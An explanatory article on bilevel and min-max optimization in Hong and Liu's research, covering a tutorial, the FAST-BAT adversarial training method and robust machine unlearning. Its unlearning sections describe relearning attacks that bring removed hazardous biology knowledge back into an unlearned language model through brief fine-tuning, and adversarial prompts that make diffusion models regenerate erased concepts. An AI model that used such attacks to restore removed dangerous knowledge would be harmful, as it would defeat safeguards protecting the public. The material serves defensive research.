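# Bilevel and min-max optimization in Mingyi Hong and Sijia Liu's work on robust unlearning

The term seems to matter most when data are scarce. The scores of MAML and iMAML on Mini-ImageNet differ by about as much as scores from repeated runs do, so I would not read much into which one ranks higher.

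## Unlearning, min-max problems and bilevel problems

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen data, knowledge or capabilities, without retraining from scratch. It began as a privacy tool for cases where a person withdraws their records and the model's operator has to remove the records' influence. With large language models (LLMs), the targets have widened to include copyrighted text and hazardous knowledge, such as biology that could help someone build a weapon. Retraining without the unwanted data would remove its influence exactly, but this is too expensive for a large model, so most methods adjust the existing weights and accept an approximate result.

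Adjusting weights towards a goal is an optimization problem, and Mingyi Hong and Sijia Liu came to unlearning from work on optimization. Hong is at the University of Minnesota and has also listed an affiliation with Amazon. Liu is at Michigan State University and has also listed an affiliation with IBM. They have published together since about 2018 on optimization algorithms, classifiers that withstand manipulated inputs, shrinking neural networks and, since 2024, unlearning.

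### The unlearning objective and its weak point

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, a paper with both Hong and Liu among its authors, write the usual objective as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta \mid D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta \mid D_r).$$

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights. The forget set $D_f$ contains examples of what the model should unlearn, and the retain set $D_r$ contains examples of what it should keep. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the unlearning target is gone. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model's other abilities are intact, and it can be the ordinary training loss on $D_r$. A popular choice for the forget loss is negative preference optimization (NPO), which adapts a method for training models on preferred and rejected answers. NPO treats the forget examples as rejected answers and uses no preferred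 ones.

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. At $\lambda = 0$, the optimizer can lower the forget loss by ruining the whole model, with no penalty. At a very large $\lambda$, the model barely changes. At values in between, the optimizer can accept less forgetting in return for more retention. BLUR, a later method from Hong, Liu and others, ranks the two losses by priority instead.

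Nothing in this objective refers to an adversary, and unlearned models face two kinds. In a relearning attack, someone takes the unlearned weights $\theta_u$ and fine-tunes them briefly to bring the removed content back:

$$\min_\delta \; \ell_{\text{relearn}}(\theta_u + \delta \mid D_f'),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the weights and $D_f'$ is a much smaller subset of the forget set. The relearning loss can simply be the negative of the forget loss, or the standard fine-tuning loss. Other attackers leave the weights alone and search for adversarial prompts, inputs that draw the removed content out of the model while it runs.

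Fan and colleagues used NPO to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion weights. The unlearned model did much worse on the relevant test questions, as intended, but one pass of fine-tuning on a few dozen forget examples (they tried 20, 40 and 60) was enough to bring harmful answers back.

The formula leaves room for this because it measures the forget loss at only one setting of the weights, on the prompts in $D_f$. A model can score well there while the loss climbs steeply a short distance away, in the direction a fine-tuning run would take, or while a reworded prompt still gets an answer. Robust unlearning must hold when someone tries to restore the removed content through prompts or changes to the weights, so it needs a different formulation. AdvUnlearn, another joint method of Hong and Liu's, adds an adversarial prompt to the objective,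 and their paper with Fan adds an adversarial change to the weights. Both use formulations in which one optimization is nested inside another.

### Min-max and bilevel problems

In a min-max problem, one side minimizes a function while the other side maximizes the same function:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; f(\theta, \phi).$$

Adversarial training is the standard example of a min-max problem in machine learning. The variable $\theta$ is again the model's weights, $\phi$ is a small change that an attacker makes to an input, and $f$ is the training loss on the altered input. The attacker chooses $\phi$ to maximize the same loss that the defender chooses $\theta$ to minimize.

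A bilevel problem also nests one optimization inside another, but the inner one may have its own objective:

$$\min_\theta \; f(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi^*(\theta) \in \arg\min_\phi \; g(\theta, \phi).$$

For each upper-level choice of $\theta$, the lower-level problem is to find a $\phi$ that minimizes $g$, and $f$ gives the loss for the resulting pair. The two levels correspond to the leader and follower in a Stackelberg game in economics, where the leader moves first, knowing how the follower will react.

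*An Introduction to Bi-level Optimization* (Zhang, Khanduri and colleagues, 2023), a tutorial Hong and Liu wrote with four colleagues, opens with the example of choosing a small training set. The upper level selects which examples to keep, within a budget, and the lower level trains a model on them. The trained model's loss on validation data measures how good the selection was. The lower level aims to fit the chosen examples, while the upper level aims to choose examples that lead to a good model. A min-max problem can't express these two purposes, because they are different but not opposed.

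The min-max problem is the special case $g = -f$, because minimizing $-f$ over $\phi$ is the same as maximizing $f$ over $\phi$. The lower level is then the attacker. Adversarial training becomes a more general bilevel problem when the attacker's objective need not be the exact negative of the defender's. *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2022), an earlier paper co-authored by Hong and Liu, uses this more general form to develop a fast training method.

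### The implicit gradient

To improve $\theta$ by gradient descent one needs the derivative of the upper-level cost, and $\theta$ affects that cost along two routes. It appears in $f$ directly, and it also moves the lower-level solution, which appears in $f$ too. Write $F(\theta) = f(\theta, \phi^*(\theta))$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \nabla_\theta f + \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi f,$$

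with everything on the right evaluated at $\phi = \phi^*(\theta)$. The factor $d\phi^*/d\theta$ is the implicit gradient: the derivative of the lower-level solution with respect to the upper-level variable.

Usually nobody has a formula for $\phi^*(\theta)$ to differentiate. But if the lower level has no constraints, its solution satisfies $\nabla_\phi g(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)) = 0$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating that equation with respect to $\theta$ gives

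$$\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\, g + \nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\, g \; \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\left[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}\, g\right]^{-1} \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\, g.$$

The matrix in brackets, the Hessian, holds the second derivatives of $g$ in $\phi$, and it has to be invertible. The formula follows from the implicit function theorem, hence the name.

A small example shows what the term is worth. Let both variables be single numbers, with

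$$f = (\theta - 1)^2 + \phi^2, \qquad g = \tfrac12 (\phi - 2\theta)^2.$$

The minimum of $g$ is at $\phi^* = 2\theta$, so the implicit gradient is 2. The formula gives the same value, since the second derivative of $g$ in $\phi$ is 1, the mixed one is $-2$, and $-(1)^{-1}(-2) = 2$. The derivative of the upper-level objective has a direct part, $2(\theta - 1)$, and an indirect part, $2 \cdot 2\phi^* = 8\theta$. Their sum, $10\theta - 2$, is zero at $\theta = 0.2$, where the objective is $0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8$.

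Without the implicit gradient, only $2(\theta - 1)$ remains, and descent settles at $\theta = 1$. The first term of the objective is then zero, but the lower-level solution has moved to $\phi = 2$, so the total is 4, five times the optimum. The shortcut treats $\phi$ as fixed, although $\phi$ increases with $\theta$.

In a min-max problem, the same shortcut of keeping only the direct part of the gradient can be harmless. If $g = -f$ and the inner problem has no constraints, then $\nabla_\phi g = 0$ at the solution, so $\nabla_\phi f = 0$ too. The implicit gradient is multiplied by $\nabla_\phi f$, so its value doesn't matter. For example, $\phi^* = \theta$ maximizes $f = (\theta - 1)^2 + 2\theta\phi - \phi^2$ over $\phi$. Substituting $\phi^*$ into $f$ gives $(\theta-1)^2 + \theta^2$, whose derivative is $4\theta - 2$. The direct part alone is $2(\theta - 1) + 2\phi^*$, which is also $4\theta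 - 2$.

This cancellation depends on solving the inner problem exactly. Suppose the attacker takes one gradient step of size ¼ from $\phi = 0$ and stops at $\phi = \theta/2$. The full derivative is then $3.5\theta - 2$ and the direct part is $3\theta - 2$, which leaves an indirect term of $0.5\theta$. If $\phi$ is constrained to a fixed set and the maximizer is unique, Danskin's theorem still gives the cancellation under mild conditions.

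### What the bilevel tutorial covers

Hong had worked on both kinds of problem before the tutorial. In 2020 he, Meisam Razaviyayn and four others published a survey of non-convex min-max optimization. That same year Hong, Hoi-To Wai, Zhaoran Wang and Zhuoran Yang proposed a two-timescale method for bilevel problems, which updates both variables together at different speeds instead of fully solving the lower-level problem before each upper-level step. The tutorial builds on both. It first circulated in 2023 and appeared in the January 2024 issue of *IEEE Signal Processing Magazine*.

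Zhang and colleagues consider only a tractable class of problems, in which the lower-level solution is unique for each $\theta$ and any lower-level constraints are linear and involve only $\phi$. For uniqueness, they mostly assume that $g$ is strongly convex in $\phi$, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere.

They justify keeping $\theta$ out of the constraints with an example in which $f = -g = \theta^2 - \theta\phi - \phi^2$ and both variables lie between $-1$ and $1$. Without further constraints, this is an easy min-max problem with its solution at $\theta = 0$. Requiring $\phi = \theta$ in the lower level changes the upper-level objective from convex to concave, leaving $-\theta^2$ to be minimized. Non-convex problems of this sort are NP-hard in general. Even constraints on $\phi$ alone cause some trouble. If the lower level minimizes $(\theta - \phi)^2$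 with $\phi$ between ½ and 1, its solution stays at ½ until $\theta$ reaches ½ and then follows $\theta$ upwards, so the implicit gradient does not exist at $\theta = ½$.

Three families of solvers handle problems inside the class. Implicit-function methods, which use the formula above, solve the lower level approximately, estimate the implicit gradient from second derivatives, and then take an upper-level step. Inverting the Hessian is the computationally demanding part. If $\phi$ is a network with $n$ weights, the Hessian has $n^2$ entries, too many to store for a large network, so practitioners approximate. The conjugate gradient method, which requires the most computation of the four options in the tutorial, finds the needed product of the inverse and a vector without forming the inverse. The option that requires the least computation sets the Hessian of the network's loss to zero and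 keeps only an added regularization term $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\phi\|^2$, so inverting the matrix amounts to dividing by $\gamma$.

Gradient unrolling avoids the inverse by running a fixed number of lower-level steps and differentiating through them. In the worked example, with steps of size ½ from $\phi = 0$, the lower level reaches $\theta$, then $1.5\theta$, then $1.75\theta$, so the estimated implicit gradient is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, compared with the true value of 2. An optimizer that unrolls one step ends up at $\theta = 0.5$, and one that unrolls three ends up at about 0.25, compared with the right answer of 0.2. More steps take more computation. In the backward version, which suits large networks best, they also take more memory, because it stores every intermediate $\phi$.

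Value-function methods turn the two levels into one by optimizing $\theta$ and $\phi$ jointly, under the constraint that $g(\theta, \phi)$ be no larger than its minimum over $\phi$. A penalty can enforce this constraint. In the worked example, the minimum of $g$ is zero, and minimizing $f + c\,g$ gives $\theta = (2+c)/(2+5c)$, which is about 0.23 for $c = 10$ and 0.203 for $c = 100$. Value-function methods can handle lower-level problems with several solutions or harder constraints, where the implicit formula fails. As of 2023, however, the versions for those harder problems needed exact gradients, whereas large-scale training uses noisy gradients from small batches of data.

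The tutorial measures an algorithm's complexity by the number of gradients it needs to bring the squared length of the upper-level gradient below $\varepsilon$. For the two-timescale method with noisy gradients, this number grows as $\varepsilon^{-5/2}$ at both levels. A 2021 algorithm by Khanduri, Hong and others reduces this to $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$ by using momentum to damp the noise at both levels. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller therefore multiplies the number of gradients by about 32, compared with 316 for the two-timescale method. These guarantees assume that the lower-level objective is strongly convex, which the training loss of a deep network is not.

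### What its experiments found

The most informative of Zhang and colleagues' own comparisons are on few-shot learning, where a model has to adapt to a new task from a few examples. The upper level chooses starting weights, and the lower level fine-tunes them on each task. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) does this by unrolling ordinary gradient steps, while iMAML uses the implicit function. First-order MAML ignores the implicit gradient, much like the shortcut in the worked example. Sign-MAML unrolls steps that use only the sign of the gradient, so computing the derivative takes very little computation. Omniglot is a set of handwritten characters, and Mini-ImageNet is a set of photographs.

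| Method | Omniglot, 1 example per class | Mini-ImageNet, 1 example per class | Mini-ImageNet, 5 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order MAML | 90.62%, 2.71 min | 46.39%, 4.32 min | 54.45%, 4.93 min |
| Sign-MAML | 91.75%, 2.85 min | 47.73%, 4.51 min | 55.12%, 4.72 min |
| MAML | 95.65%, 4.71 min | 48.77%, 15.5 min | 55.72%, 15.9 min |
| iMAML | 95.99%, 3.64 min | 49.31%, 11.6 min | 54.71%, 13.3 min |

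Ignoring the implicit gradient lowers accuracy by about five points on Omniglot. On Mini-ImageNet with five examples, the first-order method trails MAML by about one point and iMAML by almost nothing, while those two take around three times as long. A test on decoding radio signals shows a similar pattern, with MAML leading the first-order method by 98.84% to 94.46% with one example per class and by 99.66% to 99.17% with twenty. So the implicit gradient seems to matter most when data are scarce.

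In network pruning, the upper level picks which weights to keep and the lower level retrains them. The implicit-function version reached the highest accuracy on three image datasets and ran faster than the unrolled one. One-shot magnitude pruning, which has no second level, was the fastest and least accurate. Another test used digit images in which colour is a misleading cue to the label. Ordinary training averaged 49.19% accuracy, with a gap of about 91 points between its best and worst test conditions. The bilevel method averaged 69.47%, with a gap of 1.04 points. But an older single-level method had already reached 68.33%, with a gap of 2.04 points, so most of the improvement comes from training for invariance rather than from the second level.

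Several of the winning methods are the tutorial authors' own, and the networks are small. The pruning runs used ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights, compared with Zephyr's seven billion.

### The distance from the tutorial to unlearning

The tutorial does not discuss unlearning. Of the applications it covers, adversarial training is the closest to unlearning. It suggests mixture-of-experts models, prompt learning and inverse reinforcement learning as future applications.

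Researchers have since begun to relax some of these restrictions. Zhang and colleagues had described constraints that involve both variables as under-explored. In July 2025, Xiaotian Jiang presented a barrier-function method for such constraints in *Advances in Bilevel Optimization* (2025), a session that Hong and Khanduri chaired at the International Conference on Continuous Optimization (ICCOPT). The method applies when the lower level is a linear program or strongly convex. *Bilevel Learning* (2026) still lists the uniqueness requirement among the restrictive assumptions of the implicit-function approach.

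Requiring a unique minimizer is also the restriction that fits unlearning worst, because a large network can reach an equally low forget loss with many different weights. BLUR depends on having more than one minimizer, since it searches among the weights that forget well for those that retain best.

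## Fast adversarial training as a bilevel problem

Zhang and colleagues introduced fast bilevel adversarial training (FAST-BAT) in a 2022 paper. The method meets the uniqueness requirement by replacing the attacker's problem with a simpler one that has exactly one solution, and the implicit gradient then reduces to a short formula.

Adversarial training defends models such as image classifiers, which can give a wrong answer after changes to an image that no person would notice. It trains the model on the worst inputs an attacker can find within a set limit. For images the limit is usually a budget $\epsilon$ on every pixel. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the attacker may move each colour value by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. With $\theta$ and $\phi$ as before, the problem is

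$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\phi \in C} \; \ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta, x + \phi, y) \Big],$$

where $y$ is the correct label of image $x$, and $C$ contains the changes that respect the budget and leave valid pixel values.

The inner maximization makes adversarial training slow. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, clips any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and all the steps come before each weight update. In the 2022 experiments, training a small network took 121.5 minutes with a seven-step attack and 7.7 minutes with a one-step attack.

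### The one-step shortcut and how it fails

The one-step method, FAST-AT, comes from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*. It starts from a random change $z$ and takes one large step:

$$\phi = P_C\big(z + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_\phi \ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta, x + z, y))\big).$$

Here $P_C$ clips the result back into $C$, and the step size $\alpha$ is typically $1.25\epsilon$. An ordinary training step on the altered image then updates the weights. Hong and Liu later reuse this one-step attack in their unlearning work.

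Wong, Rice and Kolter also coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for the way such training fails. Accuracy against a multi-step attack suddenly drops to about zero, while the model stays accurate against the one-step attack used in training. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a case in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, describe the cause as gradient masking, in which the network changes so that its gradient, the only information a one-step attack uses, no longer points towards inputs that fool it.

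A random start makes the collapse less likely, and stopping early can preserve a checkpoint from before it. In 2020, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion proposed a more direct remedy, which penalizes the model when the gradients at an image and at a nearby point differ. Their version, FAST-AT-GA, takes about three times as long as FAST-AT.

### From the sign to the gradient

Zhang and colleagues began by asking which problem FAST-AT actually solves. Write $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ for the loss the attacker minimizes, which can be $-\ell_{\text{tr}}$. Their answer is a bilevel problem with the lower level

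$$\phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\phi \in C} \; (\phi - z)^\top \text{sign}(\nabla_\phi \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, z)) + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\|\phi - z\|^2.$$

The first term is a crude linear approximation of the attack loss that keeps only the sign of each gradient component. The second penalizes distance from $z$ and makes the minimizer unique. Completing the square gives a step from $z$ of length $1/\gamma$ in each coordinate, against the sign of the gradient, followed by clipping. With $\gamma = 1/\alpha$ and a random $z$, this is exactly the FAST-AT attack.

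A bilevel method should also account for how $\phi^*$ changes with the weights. Here $\phi^*$ almost never changes, because a small change in the weights alters the size of each slope but rarely its sign. The implicit gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, which leaves only the ordinary training step. At the rare points where a sign flips, $\phi^*$ jumps and has no derivative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that algorithms for this problem are unlikely to have strong guarantees.

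FAST-BAT puts the gradient itself where FAST-AT has the sign. The lower-level solution becomes

$$\phi^*(\theta) = P_C\big(z - \tfrac{1}{\gamma} \nabla_\phi \ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta, z)\big),$$

so a pixel with a shallow slope moves a little and a pixel with a steep one moves until it reaches its limit. The limit is easy to reach. At 8/255 the paper sets $1/\gamma$ to about 19.6, and a pixel starting from zero then needs a slope of only 0.0016. The starting point $z$ is no longer random noise either. It comes from an extra unsigned gradient step, so FAST-BAT computes two attack gradients per batch where FAST-AT computes one.

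### The implicit gradient of a clipped attack

The implicit-gradient formula for unconstrained problems relies on the lower-level objective $g$ having zero slope at its minimum. That fails for a clipped pixel, where the slope is nonzero and only the budget stops the pixel from moving further. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe a minimum under constraints:

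$$\nabla_\phi g + B_0^\top \mu = 0, \qquad B_0 \phi^* = b_0.$$

The rows of $B_0$ pick out the clipped pixels, $b_0$ holds their limits, and each entry of $\mu$ is the force with which a limit holds its pixel back. Differentiating both equations with respect to $\theta$, with the set of clipped pixels held fixed, and eliminating $\mu$ gives

$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\Big[H^{-1} - H^{-1}B_0^\top\big(B_0 H^{-1} B_0^\top\big)^{-1} B_0 H^{-1}\Big] \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\, g,$$

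where $H$ is the Hessian of $g$ in $\phi$. The first term in the brackets is the unconstrained formula. The second cancels any movement of the clipped pixels.

To avoid inverting $H$, the paper sets the attack loss's own second derivatives in the pixels to zero, which leaves $H = \gamma I$. The justification is that networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, are piecewise linear in the image. (A purely linear stand-in for the attack loss has no curvature anyway. The assumption matters because the paper takes its derivatives from the original attack loss, at $\phi^*$.) The formula shrinks to

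$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\, D \, \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\, \ell_{\text{atk}},$$

where $D$ is a diagonal mask with a 1 for each pixel strictly inside its limits and a 0 for each clipped one.

A two-pixel example shows how the mask works. Suppose both perturbations start at zero with a budget of 8 levels, and the unclipped step would move the first pixel by 5 levels and the second by 20. After clipping, the changes are 5 and 8. If a slight adjustment to a weight makes the unclipped steps 5.1 and 20.5, the clipped changes become 5.1 and 8. Only the first pixel's perturbation responds to the weight, so its mask entry is 1 and the second pixel's is 0. FAST-AT would move both pixels by 10 levels and clip them to 8, before and after the adjustment, so neither perturbation would respond.

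The weight update adds the new term to the FAST-AT step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha_1 \nabla_\theta \ell_{\text{tr}} + \frac{\alpha_2}{\gamma} \big(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}\, \ell_{\text{atk}}\big)^\top D \, \nabla_\phi \ell_{\text{tr}}.$$

If the attacker had maximized the training loss exactly, the new term would be zero. The mask removes clipped pixels, and the loss would have zero gradient with respect to any pixel inside its limits. Zhang and colleagues argue in an appendix that the constraint keeps the term nonzero even when $\ell_{\text{atk}} = -\ell_{\text{tr}}$, but their KKT conditions imply that it cancels at an exact maximum, in line with Danskin's theorem. The term is nonzero in FAST-BAT because a single linearized step leaves the maximization unfinished, so the implicit gradient here is best understood as a correction for a weak attack. The first pixel above, for example,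 stops after 5 levels, where the loss is probably still rising.

The correction is also small. The chain rule would give both terms the same learning rate, $\alpha_2 = \alpha_1$, but the paper sets $\alpha_2/\gamma = 0.1\alpha_1$, which makes $\alpha_2$ about 0.5% of $\alpha_1$ at a budget of 8/255 and about 1% at 16/255.

### The 2022 results

The main tests use CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and PreActResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights. Each figure below is an average over ten 20-epoch training runs, using the most robust checkpoint from each. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. AutoAttack is an ensemble of strong attacks, used here with the same perturbation budget as in training.

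| Method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-AT | 82.39% | 41.87% | 44.15% | 12.49% | 7.7 |
| FAST-AT-GA | 79.71% | 43.24% | 58.29% | 17.97% | 25.1 |
| Two-step PGD | 81.97% | 41.73% | 68.04% | 15.40% | not given |
| FAST-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 68.16% | 18.79% | 20.5 |
| Seven-step PGD | 81.43% | 47.05% | 61.55% | 22.99% | 121.5 |

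At 8/255, FAST-BAT has 3.3 points higher AutoAttack accuracy than FAST-AT but 2.4 points lower clean accuracy. An epoch takes 61.4 seconds with FAST-BAT and 23.1 with FAST-AT. Seven-step training is still more robust than FAST-BAT at both perturbation budgets, but takes about six times as long.

FAST-BAT's largest gain over FAST-AT, 24 points of clean accuracy at 16/255, should be read with caution. FAST-AT collapses at that budget, so the checkpoint chosen by early stopping has probably had little training. Its clean accuracy also has a standard deviation of 7.27 points between runs, against 0.25 for FAST-BAT. Ordinary two-step PGD training also avoids the collapse and nearly matches FAST-BAT on clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack, FAST-BAT is more accurate than two-step training by about 3.5 points at 8/255 and 3.4 at 16/255.

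It is unclear how much of that comes from the implicit gradient. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the extra gradient step with a random starting point, clean accuracy at 16/255 fell to 43.42%, about the same as FAST-AT's, even though the implicit-gradient term remained. They report no run with $\alpha_2 = 0$. Their test of different $\alpha_2$ values does not isolate the term either, because three of its four robust accuracies are identical to those in a test that changes $\gamma$ and $\alpha_2$ together.

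Computing the Hessian instead of setting it to zero raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 48.83% to 49.13% at 8/255 but took about a third more time, so setting it to zero seems reasonable. Images built to fool other networks were much less effective against FAST-BAT than direct attacks, leaving accuracy at 78% or more. Masked gradients would tend to produce the opposite pattern. FAST-BAT's gradients also stayed about as well aligned as FAST-AT-GA's, even though FAST-BAT doesn't penalize misalignment. On ImageNet, at the much smaller budget of 2/255, the gain over FAST-AT shrank to 1.2 points under PGD.

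The paper also proves a convergence result. With a learning rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\|\nabla L(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(L_0 - L^*) + 4\sigma^2}{\sqrt{T}} + 4\|\beta(b)\|^2,$$

where $L$ is the upper-level objective, $L_0$ and $L^*$ are its starting and minimum values, $\sigma^2$ measures gradient noise, and $\beta(b)$ is the bias of a gradient estimated from $b$ images. Zhang and colleagues allow for bias because the new term multiplies two derivatives estimated from the same batch. More training shrinks the first part of the bound but not the second. The method therefore approaches a stationary point only if the squared bias also falls as $1/\sqrt{T}$, and otherwise settles in a neighbourhood of one. The proof assumes a smooth objective as well, although clipping puts kinks in it. This is still more theory than FAST-AT had.

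### Where FAST-BAT stands now

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods under one protocol, but did not include FAST-BAT. The best fast method on CIFAR-10, NuAT, reaches 50.10% under AutoAttack at 8/255 in about 49 minutes. Multi-step training with averaged weights reaches 50.49% in 117 minutes. These figures are not comparable with FAST-BAT's 45.19%, because the benchmark trains for 100 epochs, averages the weights over time and softens the labels. Gradient alignment, the idea behind FAST-AT-GA, scores 47.99% in the benchmark, compared with 43.24% in the 2022 paper. That difference is larger than FAST-BAT's lead over FAST-AT-GA, so the published numbers don't show where FAST-BAT would rank.

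Research on catastrophic overfitting has meanwhile turned to other explanations. Pan saved a network's weights every 100 batches as it collapsed. Between two checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69–77% of its robustness, so minimizing the loss would do almost nothing to move the weights back. To prevent collapse, Pan resets the weights to their running average when robustness on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. Combined with a stronger base method, this reset reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. None of four runs collapsed with the reset, compared with two of four without it. By Pan's calculation, zero collapses in four runs is still compatible with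 a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, trace the collapse to images the model is unsure about. Training became prone to collapse when they doubled the attack budget for the quarter of each batch on which the model was least confident, but not when they doubled it for the most confident quarter. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) liken the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model learns to respond to a hidden trigger. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it to the model forgetting features that several classes share.

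None of these explanations centres on the sign operation, but there is separate evidence that changing the step helps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step with one based on a different norm, so the step also depends on the sizes of the slopes. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, this raises AutoAttack accuracy from 37.28% for plain one-step training to 46.77%. It takes 2% more time and uses no implicit gradient.

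*Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses the word "bilevel", but for the ordinary min-max problem. Its method, FGSM-PCO, blends each image's current attack with the one from the previous epoch and computes no implicit gradient. The paper does not compare FGSM-PCO with FAST-BAT.

FAST-BAT is still used as a baseline for new bilevel algorithms. Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, study a defender who sees the attacker's output but not the attacker's objective. Their method, LeGo-BiO, estimates the implicit gradient by changing one weight at a time and observing how the attack changes. A full round needs about one attack per weight, so they recommend it for problems with far fewer variables than a network's 11 million weights. In their CIFAR-10 test at 10/255, clean accuracy and accuracy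 under PGD are 76.04% and 39.84% for FAST-BAT, 77.18% and 39.08% for LeGo-BiO, and 73.34% and 32.56% for FAST-AT. Khanduri co-developed both bilevel methods, and the results have no error bars, so the gap between FAST-BAT and LeGo-BiO means little. FAST-BAT's seven-point lead over FAST-AT under PGD is less likely to be due to chance.

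## Unlearning against an attacker who changes prompts or weights

FAST-BAT defends a classifier against small changes to an image. For unlearned models, AdvUnlearn formulates defense against prompt changes as a bilevel problem, and the method Hong and Liu developed with Fan formulates defense against weight changes as a min-max problem.

### Adversarial prompts for image generators

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvUnlearn. Diffusion models produce an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a second network, the UNet, uses them to predict the noise. Here $n_\theta(x \mid c)$ is the noise the model predicts in image $x$ under prompt $c$, $n_0$ is the original model's prediction, and $\emptyset$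 is an empty prompt.

AdvUnlearn builds on an existing method, erased stable diffusion (ESD), whose loss is

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| n_\theta(x \mid c) - \big[\, n_0(x \mid \emptyset) - \eta\,\big(n_0(x \mid c) - n_0(x \mid \emptyset)\big) \big] \big\|^2 .$$

The target in square brackets starts at the prediction for an empty prompt and moves away from the concept by an amount that $\eta$ controls. AdvUnlearn applies this loss to the worst prompt near the concept's name $c_e$:

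$$\min_\theta \; \ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta, c^*) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\, \| n_\theta(x \mid \tilde c) - n_0(x \mid \tilde c) \|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad c^* \in \arg\min_{c \,\text{near}\, c_e} \mathbb{E}\,\| n_\theta(x \mid c) - n_0(x \mid c_e) \|^2 .$$

The second upper-level term is a retain loss over 243 harmless prompts $\tilde c$. The lower-level loss is small when the unlearned model responds to $c$ as the original model responded to $c_e$.

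The losses at these two levels are not exact opposites. Suppose the noise is a single number, $\eta = 1$, and the original model predicts 1 for the concept and for the attacked prompt, and 0 for an empty one. If the unlearned model predicts $p$, the attack loss is $(p-1)^2$ and the unlearning loss is $(p+1)^2$. At $p = -1$ the unlearning loss is zero. Moving to $p = -5$ would raise the attack loss from 4 to 36, but also raise the unlearning loss to 16. In a min-max version, where the defender only maximizes the attack loss, moving $p$ further from 1 would always improve the defender's objective, regardless of the effect on the images.

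Zhang and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with nudity as the concept to erase. Attack success is the share of test prompts for which an attack brings the concept back. Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so lower is better.

| Method | Part trained | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 100% | 16.70 |
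| ESD | UNet | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with plain adversarial training | UNet | 43.48% | 26.48 |
| AdvUnlearn | UNet | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |
| AdvUnlearn, one-step attack | text encoder | 28.87% | 19.92 |

Plain adversarial training makes the erasure more robust but damages ordinary images. When training the UNet, adding the retain loss repairs most of that damage but also removes most of the robustness. Training the text encoder instead gives a much better balance between robustness and image quality.

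It is hard to tell how much the adversarial prompts contribute. Applying ESD to the text encoder already blocks nearly every attack but ruins the images, and no run adds the retain loss to it without the adversarial prompts. The quality of the lower-level solution matters, since replacing the thirty-step attack with a one-step attack raises attack success by about eight points. The choice of retain prompts matters more. Attack success rises to 45.07% with prompts from a different image dataset, and to 38.03% with the usual dataset if no language model screens out prompts related to nudity.

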